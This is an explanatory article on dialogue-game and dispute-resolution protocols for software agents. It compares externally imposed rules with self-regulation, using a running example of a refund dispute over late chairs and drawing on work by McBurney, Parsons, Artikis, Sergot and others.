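# Dialogue and dispute-resolution protocols for AI agents: external rules and self-regulation

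## What an agent protocol is and what "external" and "self-regulated" mean

An agent protocol is a set of public rules for how computer programs that act on their own exchange messages. The rules fix which messages a program may send, when it may send them, and what effect they have. They matter most when the programs disagree, because each may then have a reason to stall, repeat itself or walk away. The rules are external if an outsider writes them before the argument starts, while self-regulated programs work out for themselves what to discuss, whom to ask and when to stop. Computer scientists have studied both options since the 1990s. The choice between them has become more practical now that many such programs run on large language models and deal with programs from other firms.

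### A dispute over forty chairs

Suppose an office manager has a program that orders supplies, and a furniture dealer has a program that sells them. The buyer's program ordered forty chairs for 1 June. They came on 9 June, and the buyer's program now requests a refund of a tenth of the price.

Both programs are agents. In *Dialogue Games in Multi-Agent Systems*, McBurney and Parsons follow Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings in describing an agent as something that makes its own decisions, is aware of other agents, reacts to events around it and pursues goals without waiting for a prompt. The office manager and the dealer are the principals, the people or organisations the agents act for. Different firms built the two agents, and neither firm can look inside the other's agent, so the field calls this setting an open system.

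To argue at all, the agents need some agreed types of message, or locutions. A request is a locution, and so is a refusal. Endriss, Maudet and colleagues, in *Logic-based Agent Communication Protocols*, give a protocol with five of them, which is just about big enough for the chairs:

- After a *request*, the other agent may *accept*, *refuse* or *challenge*.
- After a *challenge*, the first agent must *justify* its request.
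- After a *justify*, the other agent may once more accept, refuse or challenge.
- An *accept* or a *refuse* ends the dialogue.

The protocol permits every message in this exchange: the buyer's agent requests the refund, the seller's agent challenges the request, the buyer's agent justifies it with the dates on the order and the delivery note, and the seller's agent refuses.

The protocol does not explain why the seller's agent refused. That depends on its strategy, the private method by which an agent picks among the messages open to it. Endriss and colleagues write a protocol rule as

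request(T) ⇒ accept(T+1) ∨ refuse(T+1) ∨ challenge(T+1),

where T is the time of the message and ∨ means "or". A strategy rule has the form

P(T) ∧ C ⇒ P′(T+1).

The agent replies to message P with P′ if condition C holds in its private knowledge. The dealer might have set its agent to accept any refund request under €50, challenge any larger one, and then refuse whatever justification comes back. The buyer's agent can't see those conditions. It can check that each reply was permitted, but a dealer's agent that will never pay can easily pass that check.

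The refusal ended the dialogue, but the office manager still thinks the dealer owes money. A rule about who may speak next is separate from the decision that settles the dispute, which could come from one side giving in, a marketplace's refund policy, an arbitrator, or the two principals talking by telephone. Some protocols include such a decision, but this one does not. It also has no locution for a counter-offer, so the seller's agent cannot propose five per cent even if both principals would accept it.

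Larger protocols are usually dialogue games, in which each message counts as a move. According to McBurney and Parsons (2009), in *Dialogue Games for Agent Argumentation*, the designer of a dialogue game has to specify how a dialogue begins, the locutions, which of them may or must follow which, the order of speakers and how the dialogue ends. The designer also specifies the commitments that agents take on through their messages. If the seller's agent asserts that the chairs left the warehouse on 30 May, the assertion goes into a public record called the commitment store, and the other side can then demand a justification or a retraction. The store need not match what the agent believes. Other rules cover conflicting commitments, for instance whether a later assertion overwrites an earlier one that contradicts it.

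### Which dialogues are disputes

The argumentation theorists Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe sorted dialogues by what the participants know at the start, what each of them wants and what they want in common. As McBurney and Parsons present the scheme, it has six main types, which can all be illustrated with the chair order. In information-seeking, the buyer's agent asks for the tracking record, which the seller's agent has. In inquiry, neither agent knows why the lorry was late, and they try to find out together. In persuasion, one agent tries to get the other to accept a claim, such as that the date on the order was binding. In negotiation, they bargain over something scarce, here the money. In deliberation, they decide jointly how to get ten missing armrests to the office by Friday. In eristic dialogue, they only trade accusations, in a quarrel that takes the place of a fight.

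Persuasion and negotiation are disputes in the ordinary sense, the first over a claim and the second over who gets what. An eristic exchange is also a dispute, though nobody in it is trying to settle anything. Deliberation is a borderline case because the participants share responsibility for a decision but may want different things from it. Inquiry and information-seeking are not disputes, although a dispute often includes one or the other.

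Real exchanges mix the types. McBurney and Parsons describe a purchase that begins with questions about a product, becomes persuasion when the seller promotes a feature, and ends in negotiation, possibly without either party noticing the changes. This makes rules harder to write, because locutions that suit one type may not suit the next. One early protocol offered agents only *assert*, *accept*, *question* and *challenge*, which were enough for persuasion, inquiry and information-seeking. Its designers had to add *request*, *promise* and *refuse* before agents could use it to negotiate.

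### From message languages to conversation policies

The first widely used language for messages between agents was KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, developed in the early 1990s in a project sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency. KQML was designed with knowledge bases in mind, and its original specification did not define the exact meaning of the locutions. According to Lillis (2012), in *Internalising Interaction Protocols as First-Class Programming Elements in Multi Agent Systems*, users soon developed incompatible dialects. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a standards body founded in 1996, responded with FIPA ACL, which has 22 locutions, each with formal conditions on what the sender must believe and intend. Critics said that there were too many locutions and that the conditions were impossible to check, and several agent programming languages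 ignored the conditions. FIPA ACL also gave agents no means to argue, so McBurney and Parsons proposed five extra locutions, including *challenge* and *retract*. The agents now entering use are built differently. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe a large language model running in a loop in which it plans a step, acts through software tools, observes the result and repeats. Such agents can write to each other in plain English, and newer standards such as A2A (Agent2Agent) and MCP (Model Context Protocol) connect them to other agents and to tools.

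A shared language, formal or plain, doesn't settle which message should follow which. Greaves, Holmback and Bradshaw, in *What Is a Conversation Policy?* (2000), called this the Basic Problem. In any expressive language, an agent can pursue one goal through several messages, and one message can serve several goals, so the receiver cannot reliably infer the purpose from the words. People rely on shared context, which the agents of 2000 mostly lacked. Language models are much better at using context, but a polite request for "more details on the delivery" can still be either a real question or a way to delay until a deadline passes. Greaves and colleagues proposed a remedy they called the conversation policy, by which they meant any public constraint on the messages that agents exchange.

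Lillis distinguishes two sources of such policies. In a prescriptive policy, a designer sets the acceptable sequences of messages before the system runs. Under an emergent policy, the agents decide for themselves how the exchange should go, often from their understanding of what each message does. Smith, Cohen and colleagues (1998), in *Designing conversation policies using joint intention theory*, had already allowed for both, with emergent policies for the more intelligent agents. They added that, in either case, an agent must honour the obligations its messages create. Nodine (1997), in *Facilitating Open Communication in Agent Systems*, argued that an open system needs a common set of prescriptive policies.

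Some policies fall between the two. Greaves and colleagues describe loose policies that fix only landmarks, for example that someone must make an offer before anyone can accept one. Between landmarks, the agents may ask about payment, partial bids or anything else, in any order.

"External" and "self-regulated" make a similar distinction, but they are about who has authority over the sequence, while the older pair of terms is mainly about whether the sequence exists in advance. A protocol is external if someone other than the participating agents wrote it and the agents cannot change it during the dialogue. Under self-regulation, the agents decide what to discuss, whom to ask and when to stop, a contrast that Gerard Vreeswijk drew in 2005 for disputes between agents. Endriss and colleagues note that agents may agree on a protocol before they start, instead of receiving it from a designer.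 If the two agents in the chair dispute did that and kept to the five locutions, they would follow a fixed sequence that no outsider had imposed. The procedure they used to choose it is a meta-protocol. If they could also reopen the choice during the dialogue by a set procedure, for example to add a *counter-offer* that both sides approve, the protocol would be amendable.

### Four questions that place an arrangement

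Most real arrangements fall between the extremes. To place one, it helps to ask who writes the rules, who may change them during a run, who judges whether a rule has been broken, and what happens if it has.

Who writes the rules depends a good deal on who has power over the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent and can impose whatever rules it likes. Under federated governance, several organisations put their agents into a shared environment on agreed terms, as the dealer and the office might on a trading platform. In an open environment, there is no central authority, so any common rules have to come from the participants or from the infrastructure they share.

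The three main arrangements differ most clearly in how much agents can change the rules during a run. Agents under an external protocol can't change them at all, agents under an amendable protocol can make the changes its procedure allows, and self-regulating agents can drop or replace a rule whenever they settle on something else.

Enforcing a rule requires someone who can tell when an agent breaks it. FIPA ACL permits an agent to send an *inform* only if it believes the content, and in an open system no one can verify that. Inspecting the agent's program code might not help either, because McBurney and Parsons remark that a clever enough agent can fake any internal state the rules require. Endriss and colleagues therefore define whether a message is legal only by the messages before it, which anyone with the transcript can check.

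Even when a protocol is external, someone has to check that the messages follow it. Lillis had undergraduates in Shanghai program agents for a stock-trading game with written protocols. To buy shares, an agent had to receive a proposal from the broker and accept it before the broker confirmed the sale. Of the 20 students who worked without his conversation-checking software, only three wrote agents that always verified the order of messages, and eleven never verified it at all. An agent that didn't check would accept confirmation of a purchase it had never agreed to, so a dishonest broker could sell it anything. Lillis found the weakness by reading the code, not by attacking the agents, and the students had three hours and little experience. But none of the nine professional developers in a second group wrote an agent that always checked, even after two more weeks. The protocol was external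 by any definition, but it gave most of these agents little protection.

The mildest consequence of an illegal message is that the receiver ignores it. The receiver can also reply *not-understood*, which FIPA ACL provides for. Lillis's software flags the message and leaves the state of the conversation unchanged. A platform that checks messages in transit can refuse to deliver an illegal one, though Endriss and colleagues think this fits poorly with the spirit of an open system. Outside the dialogue, a marketplace might suspend the dealer or award the refund.

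The four answers can vary independently. For example, a marketplace may write all the rules but rely on the two agents to notice when either breaks one. The protocol is still external, because that depends only on who wrote it and whether the agents can change it.

### Goals, predictability and control

Whether one arrangement is better than another depends on what one wants from it, and three criteria recur in the literature.

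Goal achievement is how fully an agent accomplishes what its principal sent it to do. The definition has to name an agent because, as McBurney and Parsons insist, only the participants in a dialogue have goals, not the dialogue itself. Some participants enter a negotiation to reach a deal, while others want to delay one, collect information or send a signal to a third party. The number of agreements is therefore a poor measure of success. For example, the seller's agent achieved the dealer's goal by refusing the refund.

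Predictability is how well an observer who knows the rules can anticipate the moves, length and outcome of a dialogue. The moves in the five-locution protocol are fairly predictable, since a request has three possible replies and a challenge only one. The length is hard to predict because the agents may repeat *challenge* and *justify* forever unless someone adds a limit on messages or time. The outcome can't be predicted from the rules alone because it depends on the agents' private strategies. Greaves and colleagues describe the limiting case, where the policies are so tight that only one sequence of messages can serve a given goal. An observer could then predict nearly everything, but the agents would have almost nothing left to decide.

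Controllability is how far a named party can monitor, stop or redirect a dialogue. Writers use the word "control" in two senses. McBurney and Parsons define agents as software "with control over their own execution", and in that sense self-regulating agents have more control than others, since they run their own dialogue. Reid and colleagues are concerned with human oversight and control, meaning people's power over the agents. Giving agents more control over their own dialogue need not reduce people's control over them. The office manager could let the agents argue however they like and still require her approval before any settlement takes effect, while a rigid marketplace protocol might leave both principals unable to halt the exchange once it has begun.

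## The case for fixed external rules

When the rules are fixed before the agents meet, a designer can study them in advance. The designer can prove that every dialogue will end, set an upper limit on its length, and work out which kinds of agent could mislead which others. This is much harder when the agents make up the procedure as they go. Simon Parsons, Michael Wooldridge, Peter McBurney and Leila Amgoud proved much of this in the early 2000s, and their results are the best argument for external protocols. They also show how much power the rule-writer has over who wins.

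### A dialogue game written out

*Properties and complexity of some formal inter-agent dialogues* (Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud, 2003) specifies a complete dialogue game for agents that reason in propositional logic.

The agents argue about propositions, such as "the dealer owes a refund". An agent can *assert* a proposition or a set of them, *accept* what the other agent has asserted, or *question* the other agent about a proposition. It can also *challenge* a proposition, which obliges the other agent to give its argument. Only asserting and accepting require an agent to first pass a test on its own reasoning. Both commitment stores start empty. Asserting or accepting a proposition adds it to the speaker's store, while a challenge or a question changes neither store. There is no *retract*, so the stores can only grow.

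An argument in this system is a pair (H, h), where h is the conclusion and H is a set of premises from the agent's knowledge base. The premises must imply h, must not contradict each other, and must all be needed to imply h. One argument undercuts another if its conclusion denies one of the other's premises. Premises are ranked in layers, and an argument is only as strong as its weakest premise. An argument is acceptable if each of its undercutters is either weaker than it or defeated by other acceptable arguments.

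The persuasion protocol sets the order in which agents use the locutions. The first agent asserts its claim. The second accepts the claim if it can, asserts the opposite if it can argue for that, and otherwise must challenge the claim. The first agent answers a challenge with its premises, and the second responds to each premise in turn in the same way. An agent that has no legal move left concedes, and the dialogue stops as soon as either agent repeats a locution.

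Suppose the buyer's agent asserts r, that the dealer owes a refund. The seller's agent has no argument for or against r, so it challenges r. The buyer's agent replies with two premises: l, that the chairs arrived after the date on the order, and l → r, that a late delivery entitles the buyer to a refund. Its store now contains all three propositions. The delivery note confirms l, and the seller's agent has no argument against l → r, so it accepts both premises and then has to accept r.

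The dialogue would go differently if the seller's agent had a stronger argument that the date was only an estimate. According to Parsons and colleagues, it would then end before the buyer's agent could argue about the grounds for that counter-argument, which they admit seems unnatural. The system also assumes that both agents rank the premises in the same way and never revise the ranking. The buyer's agent can therefore win by supplying a fact that the seller's agent lacked, but it can't persuade the seller's agent to give more weight to a fact that both already knew, which is what many real disputes are about.

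### Who may repeat an argument

A ban on repetition looks like housekeeping, but a rule of this kind can decide who wins. The easiest way to see it is to leave out the locutions and use the model that Phan Minh Dung published in 1995, in which the only thing that matters about an argument is which others it attacks. Take three arguments about the chairs:

- **A:** The dealer owes a refund, because the chairs came eight days late.
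- **B:** The chairs were not late, because the dealer's call log shows that the office agreed to 9 June.
- **C:** The office never agreed to 9 June, because its own call log shows that it turned the new date down.

B attacks A. B and C attack each other, since each log contradicts the other. There are no other attacks.

In the two-party game, a proponent opens with argument A and an opponent tries to refute it. Each player must answer the other's last argument with one that attacks it, and a player with no legal answer loses. Suppose the opponent answers A with B, and the proponent answers B with C. Only B attacks C, so the opponent must repeat B, and the proponent must then repeat C. Without a rule about repetition, the game would never end.

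In one version of the game, the opponent may not repeat an argument. After the proponent plays C, the opponent has no reply left, so the proponent wins. In the other version, the proponent may not repeat an argument. The opponent answers C with B, and the proponent loses because it cannot use C again.

Each version matches a standard of acceptance in Dung's model. The first tests for credulous acceptance, which requires only that A belong to some set of arguments that has no internal conflict and answers every attack on its members. A and C form such a set, because C answers B. The second tests whether A belongs to the grounded set, which starts with the arguments that nothing attacks and adds whatever they defend. Here every argument has an attacker, so the grounded set is empty. *Proof Theories and Algorithms for Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, by Modgil and Caminada, covers games of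 this type as proof procedures for Dung's model. In *Grounded Semantics as Persuasion Dialogue*, Caminada and Podlaszewski describe an argument as meeting the grounded standard exactly when its proponent can persuade a maximally sceptical opponent.

So whoever picks the repetition rule also picks the standard of proof. With only one call log against another, a marketplace that used the credulous game would award the refund, and one that used the grounded game would leave the money with the dealer. There can be reasons to choose either game. Prakken's *Combining sceptical epistemic reasoning with credulous practical reasoning* starts from the idea that in some contexts people should be sceptical about what is true and credulous about what to do, and it combines the two kinds of game accordingly. On that view, the marketplace should use the grounded game to decide which log is right.

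The rule matters this much only because the evidence is deadlocked. If the office had a signed email from the dealer acknowledging its refusal, B would no longer attack C, and the proponent would win both games by playing C once.

### Why the dialogue has to end

The five-locution protocol for the chair dispute allowed the agents to challenge and justify forever. An earlier protocol by Amgoud, Nicolas Maudet and Parsons had a similar flaw, because an agent could ask about any proposition at almost any point. Parsons and colleagues prove that ending the dialogue at the first repetition guarantees termination. Each agent has a finite knowledge base, so it can say only finitely many things before it must repeat itself.

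On its own this guarantee is weak, because an agent may assert any set of propositions, and twenty propositions form more than a million sets. The protocols also restrict the order of locutions, which gives a much lower limit on dialogue length. The maximum length grows in proportion to the size of the answering agent's knowledge base in information-seeking dialogues, the larger of the two knowledge bases in persuasion, and the two combined in inquiry. Doubling what the agents know therefore roughly doubles the limit, whereas under the weaker proof it would square the number of possible sets.

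A platform could enforce the ban on repetition from the transcript, without the agents' help. But the proof depends on a finite set of propositions and an exact test for repetition, and neither is available when agents write in plain English. An agent can reword the same challenge each time, or invent a new premise whenever the other side questions the last one. A limit on the number of messages would be safer for such agents, though it would sometimes cut off an honest argument.

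### What the agents have to be like

A dialogue can end on time but badly, for instance with an agent accepting something it had good reason to reject. To determine when this can happen, Parsons and colleagues define agent attitudes, the tests an agent applies before it asserts or accepts a proposition. The agent runs these tests on its own knowledge together with the contents of the other agent's commitment store.

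| Test | Agent that uses it to assert | Agent that uses it to accept |
|---|---|---|
| There is some argument for p | confident | credulous |
| There is an argument for p, and no stronger one for not-p | careful | cautious |
| There is an acceptable argument for p | thoughtful | sceptical |

A credulous agent applies a weaker test than the credulous game, since it will accept a claim even if the argument for it cannot answer an attack. Some claims pass both the careful and thoughtful tests, but some pass only the careful test and others only the thoughtful one. For example, an argument for p may beat every argument for not-p but lose to an argument that denies one of its premises. A careful agent could then assert p, but a thoughtful one could not.

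In the paper's definition, one agent misleads another if it convinces the other of something it would not accept itself. An agent that is confident when it speaks and sceptical when it listens can mislead a credulous or cautious listener, because it holds its own claims to a lower standard than other agents' claims. A thoughtful and sceptical agent can't, and neither can a careful and cautious one, because each checks its own claims as strictly as it checks others'. A credulous agent can't mislead either, but only because it would believe anything it is able to say. It is also easy to mislead, since any agent with an argument for p can convince it of p, even if the credulous agent has a stronger argument for the opposite.

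The most reassuring result is that when two agents are both thoughtful and sceptical, one can convince the other of p only if both have an acceptable argument for p when the dialogue ends. Parsons and colleagues point out that the agents may still be wrong because they lack information, and that nothing stops an agent with a strong enough reason from lying.

An open system may also include agents with none of these attitudes, such as the dealer's agent that refuses whatever justification it receives. The result doesn't cover such an agent, and on the transcript it would look just like a sceptical agent with a private counter-argument. The guarantee about outcomes is therefore much harder to rely on than the guarantee that the dialogue will end.

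Even a well-meaning agent may be unable to follow its attitude, because the required tests take so much computation. Deciding whether a knowledge base contains any argument for a given conclusion is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Such problems are thought to be hard even for a computer that could look up the answer to any NP problem in one step. Deciding whether anything undercuts an argument is equally hard. So is checking that an argument has no unnecessary premises, which is complete for the complementary class, Π₂ᵖ. Most of the difficulty comes from logical proof, since in the worst case an agent has to search through the subsets of everything it knows and test what each one implies.

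These are worst cases, and agents could reduce the time they need to establish a proof by using a simpler language. If they state their knowledge as Horn clauses, which are rules of the form "if these facts hold, then so does that one", that time rises much more slowly as their knowledge grows. However, Horn clauses cannot express some things, such as an open choice between two explanations. An agent could also estimate whether an argument is acceptable instead of searching, but then it would no longer be sceptical in the sense that the theorem requires.

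### When tactics decide the outcome

*An analysis of formal inter-agent dialogues* (Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud, 2002) left open whether the order of the arguments affects the outcome. *On the Outcomes of Formal Inter-agent Dialogues* (Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud, 2003), which studies the same protocols, showed that it can. It uses an abstract example that fits the chairs quite well.

Because the chairs came late, the buyer's agent can argue either that the warehouse must have dispatched them late or that the haulier must have made a mistake. From either claim, it can conclude that the dealer owes a refund. The seller's agent believes that the warehouse was late. It also believes that a late dispatch and a mistake by the haulier rule each other out, which the buyer's agent does not know. All the premises are equally strong.

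If the buyer's agent opens by blaming the warehouse, the seller's agent has no objection and accepts. If it opens by blaming the haulier, it loses. The seller's agent can object that the warehouse was at fault and the haulier therefore was not. The buyer's agent can't then switch to blaming the warehouse, because its argument about the haulier is on the record and the seller's agent can use it to attack the argument about the warehouse. The two explanations block each other, as B and C did in the grounded game, even though both lead to the same refund. Parsons and colleagues state this result for agents with any of the attitudes.

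An agent can also win by leaving something out. Suppose the buyer's agent knows that the office was shut on 1 June, but not that this matters. The seller's agent knows of a clause that cancels the refund if nobody could have taken delivery on the due date, but not that the office was shut. Together, these facts make a stronger argument against the refund than the buyer's agent has for it. If the closure never comes up, the seller's agent accepts the claim. This can happen even when both agents are thoughtful and sceptical and neither has lied.

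Parsons and colleagues describe two views on whether the outcome of a dialogue should depend on how well the agents choose their arguments. On the first view it should, because a principal may well want an agent that is good at choosing arguments, and that skill would be of little benefit if what the two sides know settled the outcome in advance. The second view comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for self-interested participants. The result of an auction should depend on how much the bidders value the goods and not on the order of the bids, and by the same reasoning the result of a dialogue should depend on what the agents know. Parsons and colleagues say that the right choice depends on the context, but they do not work out which contexts call for which view.

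For designers who want to remove the effect of tactics, the paper gives a condition. The order of assertions makes no difference exactly when the agents end up accepting what would be acceptable if they pooled everything they know. (One half of the proof takes it for granted that the protocol would have let somebody raise the missing argument.) The crudest way to meet the condition is to make both agents assert their entire knowledge bases, which wastes a great deal of communication and computing. It would be better to assert only what bears on the claim, but the agents can't always tell what that is, as with the office closure. The paper therefore falls back on three changes to the protocols:

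- An agent that faces a challenge must give every argument it has for the proposition, not just one.
- At each step of a proof, the agent must assert every implication that might form the next step.
- The agents no longer have to take turns.

The first two changes work only if agents disclose what they know, and in an open system nobody can check that they have. The buyer's agent would have to volunteer a fact that would lose its principal the refund. Auction designers handle a similar problem by setting payments so that honest bids are in the bidder's interest. Parsons and colleagues borrow the aim of mechanism design but propose no such incentive, so their remedy suits agents with a common owner better than it suits the dealer and the office.

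### Thirteen desiderata

In *Desiderata for dialogue-game protocols for agent interactions*, McBurney and Parsons list the qualities a good protocol should have. They assume that the agents are free to join and leave.

| Desideratum | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Dialogue purpose | The game has a stated aim, and its rules help to achieve it |
| Individual purposes | Agents can pursue their own goals within that aim |
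| Formal inclusiveness | Any qualified and willing agent can take part |
| Transparency | Agents know the rules beforehand, including which commitments bind them outside the dialogue |
| Fairness | The rules treat agents equally or state openly where they do not |
| Soundness of argumentation | The game follows a specific theory of argument, at least at the outset |
| Externalization | The rules refer only to verifiable messages and never to mental states |
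| Encouragement of resolution | The rules make it easier to reach a normal ending |
| Rule-consistency | The rules do not lead to deadlocks or endless cycles |
| Discouragement of disruption | The rules discourage behaviour such as constant repetition |
| Self-transformation | Agents can change their preferences and retract commitments, perhaps on conditions |
| System simplicity | Each locution has a definite function, and the rules are as simple as the other aims allow |
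| Computational simplicity | The game demands as little computation as possible |

The list comes from their experience of designing protocols, and they give little justification for it, so it is more useful as a checklist than as evidence. The protocols of Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud do well on some points. They rule out constant repetition, and an agent that passes its assertion test can always answer a challenge, so the dialogue won't stall at that point. In persuasion, the agent that opens bears the burden of proof and loses if there is a draw, which the fairness requirement allows as long as the rules make this explicit. But without a *retract* move the protocols leave little room for self-transformation, and the complexity results are hard to reconcile with computational simplicity.

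Externalization causes the most trouble. McBurney and Parsons fault two existing protocols for imposing conditions on mental states, including the protocol by Amgoud, Maudet and Parsons that introduced the thoughtful and sceptical attitudes. If a designer removes the attitudes, anyone can check the rules from the transcript, but the theorem about misleading no longer applies. Keeping them preserves the theorem, but only for agents that have these attitudes, and nobody can tell from outside which agents do. Removing the attitudes seems better when the agents belong to strangers, because the remaining guarantee, though weaker, can be verified without trusting the other side.

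Other items on the list are also in tension. A strict rule against disruption may stop an agent from withdrawing a claim for good reasons, and McBurney and Parsons accept that the balance will vary with the application. Under the item on soundness, participants are free agents who should be able to change the rules during a dialogue if they want to, so the list is not simply a defence of fixed rules.

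McBurney and Parsons also make a claim about negotiation that seems too strong. They say that any deal free agents reach under such a protocol will be Pareto optimal, meaning that no other deal would make one side better off without making the other worse off. Freedom to walk away ensures only that each side prefers the deal to no deal. The two agents might settle on a 10% refund when both principals would have preferred a larger discount on the next order, because neither agent brought it up.

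### How far the rules can be loosened

External rules can be more flexible than the ones above. A designer can let agents return to earlier points, make several assertions in one turn, or speak out of turn, and still set these rules before the dialogue starts. The inquiry protocol shows why a designer might want this flexibility. Suppose the two agents are trying to find out whether the lorry was late for a reason that counts as the dealer's fault. The seller's agent knows that either a broken loading ramp or a missing driver would count. The buyer's agent knows that the driver was missing. If the seller's agent mentions the ramp first, the buyer's agent has nothing to add and the inquiry fails, even though the two agents together knew enough to answer the question.

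Parsons and colleagues fix this with a second protocol, in which an agent asserts all the relevant implications at once and may pass if it has nothing to contribute. The dialogues tend to be longer, but their maximum length still grows in proportion to what the two agents know. Even so, the agents can miss a proof that is available to them. Only the agent whose turn it is may make an assertion, and each assertion must connect to what the agents have just said, so an agent may lose the chance to state a crucial fact. Parsons and colleagues suggest letting agents extend the proof at any point, and they hoped to add backtracking to persuasion as well.

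Parsons, McBurney and Wooldridge, in *Some preliminary steps towards a meta-theory for formal inter-agent dialogues*, compare whole classes of protocol, assuming thoughtful and sceptical agents. They build dialogues from two short exchanges. In the first, one agent challenges a claim, the other gives the premises behind it, and the challenger accepts or rejects the claim. In the second, one agent announces a claim and asserts it, and the other accepts or rejects it. The classes differ in how they allow these exchanges to follow or nest inside one another.

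In the most rigid class, which includes the information-seeking protocol, the agents can examine only one claim and its premises. A looser class lets them argue first about a claim and then about its opposite. In the loosest class, each kind of exchange may contain the other, so an agent can answer a premise with a counter-claim, the other agent can attack the premises of that counter-claim, and they can continue for as long as they have something new to say. Under these rules, the buyer's agent could reply that the person who agreed to 9 June on the telephone had no authority to change the order. The designer has given the agents more permitted combinations, but they still do not decide whom to ask or when to stop, unlike the agents in Vreeswijk's agent-led model.

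This freedom affects the possible outcomes of a dialogue as well as its length. Suppose the buyer's agent initially believes that the dealer owes a refund and the seller's agent believes the opposite. If they argue about the claim and then about its opposite, as the middle class allows, at most one of them can change its mind. In the loosest class, each can adopt the other's original belief. The buyer's agent first persuades the seller's agent that the refund is due. The seller's agent then mentions an apparently unrelated fact, which completes an argument against the refund that only the buyer's agent can see. The buyer's agent then gives up its claim.

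Under the loosest class of protocols, the agents at some stage agree on everything they would have agreed on under the middle class, but they may drop it later when more information comes out. The result depends partly on when the dialogue stops. A message limit added to keep a flexible protocol from running on may therefore determine the refund, just as the repetition rule did in the game with the two call logs.

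## External rules that agents can break

The proofs about dialogue games assume that both agents make only the moves the protocol allows, but nobody can count on that in an open system. The agents don't necessarily share a goal, as Artikis and Sergot point out in *Executable Specification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, and no one can predict their behaviour in advance. An agent may break a rule by accident, perhaps because its programmer misread the protocol, or on purpose to serve its principal, and the transcript often looks the same in both cases.

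A designer can try to make a rule impossible to break by putting software between the agents that blocks illegal messages. Alternatively, the designer can leave the agents able to break the rule and attach a consequence to doing so.

### Blocking a message or penalising it

Blocking requires a mediator, a program that every message must pass through. *A Hybrid Architecture for Multi-Party Conversational Systems* (de Bayser, Cavalin and colleagues, 2017) describes one from a framework called M-Law. It intercepts each message, checks it against the system's laws and forwards it if it complies. Otherwise it blocks the message and applies any penalty the law specifies. If a marketplace allowed each agent three challenges, the mediator would not deliver a fourth.

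Naftaly Minsky published the first ideas of this kind in 1987 and later developed them into law-governed interaction. In his system, programs called controllers watch the agents, block what the law forbids and enforce what it requires. A law can depend on what has happened so far, so a limit on challenges is easy to write. But de Bayser and colleagues point out that the vocabulary comes from computer networks, with primitives for sending, forwarding and reconnecting. Electronic institutions, a later approach, describe the exchange in terms closer to those of a human organisation. The designer defines roles, divides the activity into scenes, and states what agents in each role may or must do. In the FishMarket, an electronic auction house, programs called interagents enforce the auction rules on buyers and sellers.

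Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot named this strategy regimentation in 1993 and argued that it is rarely desirable and not always practical. Artikis and Sergot add that agents may stay away from a system that is too rigid, and that violations can still occur if the mediator is faulty. A mediator also can't prevent some breaches. It can count challenges, but it can't check whether the chairs left the warehouse on 30 May, so it can't block a false claim about the date. It also has no message to block if the dealer promises ten armrests and doesn't send them.

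### Power, permission and capability

If agents can break rules, the designer has to decide what effect a forbidden act has. Artikis and Sergot borrow an example from the logician David Makinson. A church forbids a priest to marry a couple when only one of them belongs to its religion, unless they promise to bring up their children in it. If he marries them without the promise, he may face a reprimand, but the marriage is valid. He had the institutional power to marry them, meaning that under the church's rules his performing the ceremony counts as a marriage, but he did not have permission. If he had been ill in bed, he would still have had the power, but not the physical capability.

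The same distinctions apply in NetBill, a protocol for selling digital goods. After a consumer accepts a merchant's quote, the consumer sends a payment order to a trusted intermediary, the merchant sends it the goods, and the intermediary completes the exchange. In Artikis and Sergot's version, a consumer that accepts a quote it can't afford breaks a rule, but the contract is binding. If it accepts an expired quote, there is no contract, because its power to accept ended with the quote. It makes sense to treat the two cases differently because the merchant can see whether its own quote has expired but may have no access to the consumer's bank balance. If lack of funds made a contract void, the merchant could never be sure that an acceptance was binding.

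### A disputation with a referee

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher published a theory of formal disputation in 1977, and the computer scientist Gerhard Brewka restated it in logic in 2001. Artikis, Sergot and Pitt (2006), in *An Executable Specification of a Formal Argumentation Protocol*, turned Brewka's version into rules a computer can run, but left out his provision for debating the rules themselves.

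The procedure has three roles. The proponent claims a thesis, the opponent may question it, and the determiner declares a winner. In the chair dispute, the buyer's agent would be the proponent, claiming that the dealer owes a refund. The seller's agent would be the opponent, and the marketplace could supply the determiner. The proponent and opponent take turns of a fixed length, and the determiner picks the winner after the time for argument runs out.

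| Move | When it is proper | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The speaker does not yet hold the proposition | The speaker holds it, and the other side has it as "unconfirmed" unless it already held it |
| Concede | The speaker has it as unconfirmed | The speaker holds it |
| Deny | The speaker has it as unconfirmed | The speaker does not hold it |
| Retract | The speaker holds it | The speaker drops it, and so does the other side if it had not yet replied |
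| Declare a winner | That side is winning, or neither side is, and the determiner has not already declared for it | That side becomes the winner |

Artikis and colleagues write the rules on three levels. The physical capability level defines which messages an agent can send. In their example, the disputants can send any of their four moves at any time, and no mediator stops them. The protocol level defines which moves are proper, as in the table, and which are timely. A disputant's move is timely during that disputant's turn, and a declaration is timely only at the end. The normative level defines what agents may or must do, and what happens if they don't comply.

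A move can be acceptable at one level but not at another. If the buyer's agent spent its whole turn claiming and retracting the refund, every move would be proper and timely, but a designer could still forbid the pattern because it does nothing to resolve the dispute. Conversely, the rules tolerate a certain number of moves made out of turn.

That tolerance comes from how objections work. Suppose the seller's agent denies the refund during the buyer's turn. The denial is proper but untimely, and it takes effect unless another participant objects before the next move. The buyer's agent might let it stand, for example to save time. An objection does not cancel a move that was both proper and timely. Similarly, under Robert's Rules of Order, the manual for meetings, irregularities stand unless a member objects.

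An agent could exploit this by constantly speaking out of turn, so that the other side has to object every time. Artikis and colleagues therefore permit each disputant ten such moves and sanction it for the eleventh. If the dispute is still unresolved at the end, an opponent with no sanction of its own can block a declaration in favour of the offender. This doesn't guarantee that the unsanctioned side wins, and an offender that has already won the argument loses nothing.

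An agent's silence can decide a dispute. After the buyer's agent claims the refund, the seller's agent can concede or deny the claim, and until it does, the claim is unconfirmed on its side. Under Rescher's principle that silence implies consent, an unconfirmed claim counts as accepted. If the seller's agent never replies, both sides count as accepting the thesis, and the determiner must declare for the buyer. Artikis and colleagues make the principle optional. Without it, the dispute is unresolved, and the determiner may choose either side. The principle prevents sellers from avoiding refunds by stalling, but it also penalizes a seller whose agent couldn't reply because its server was down.

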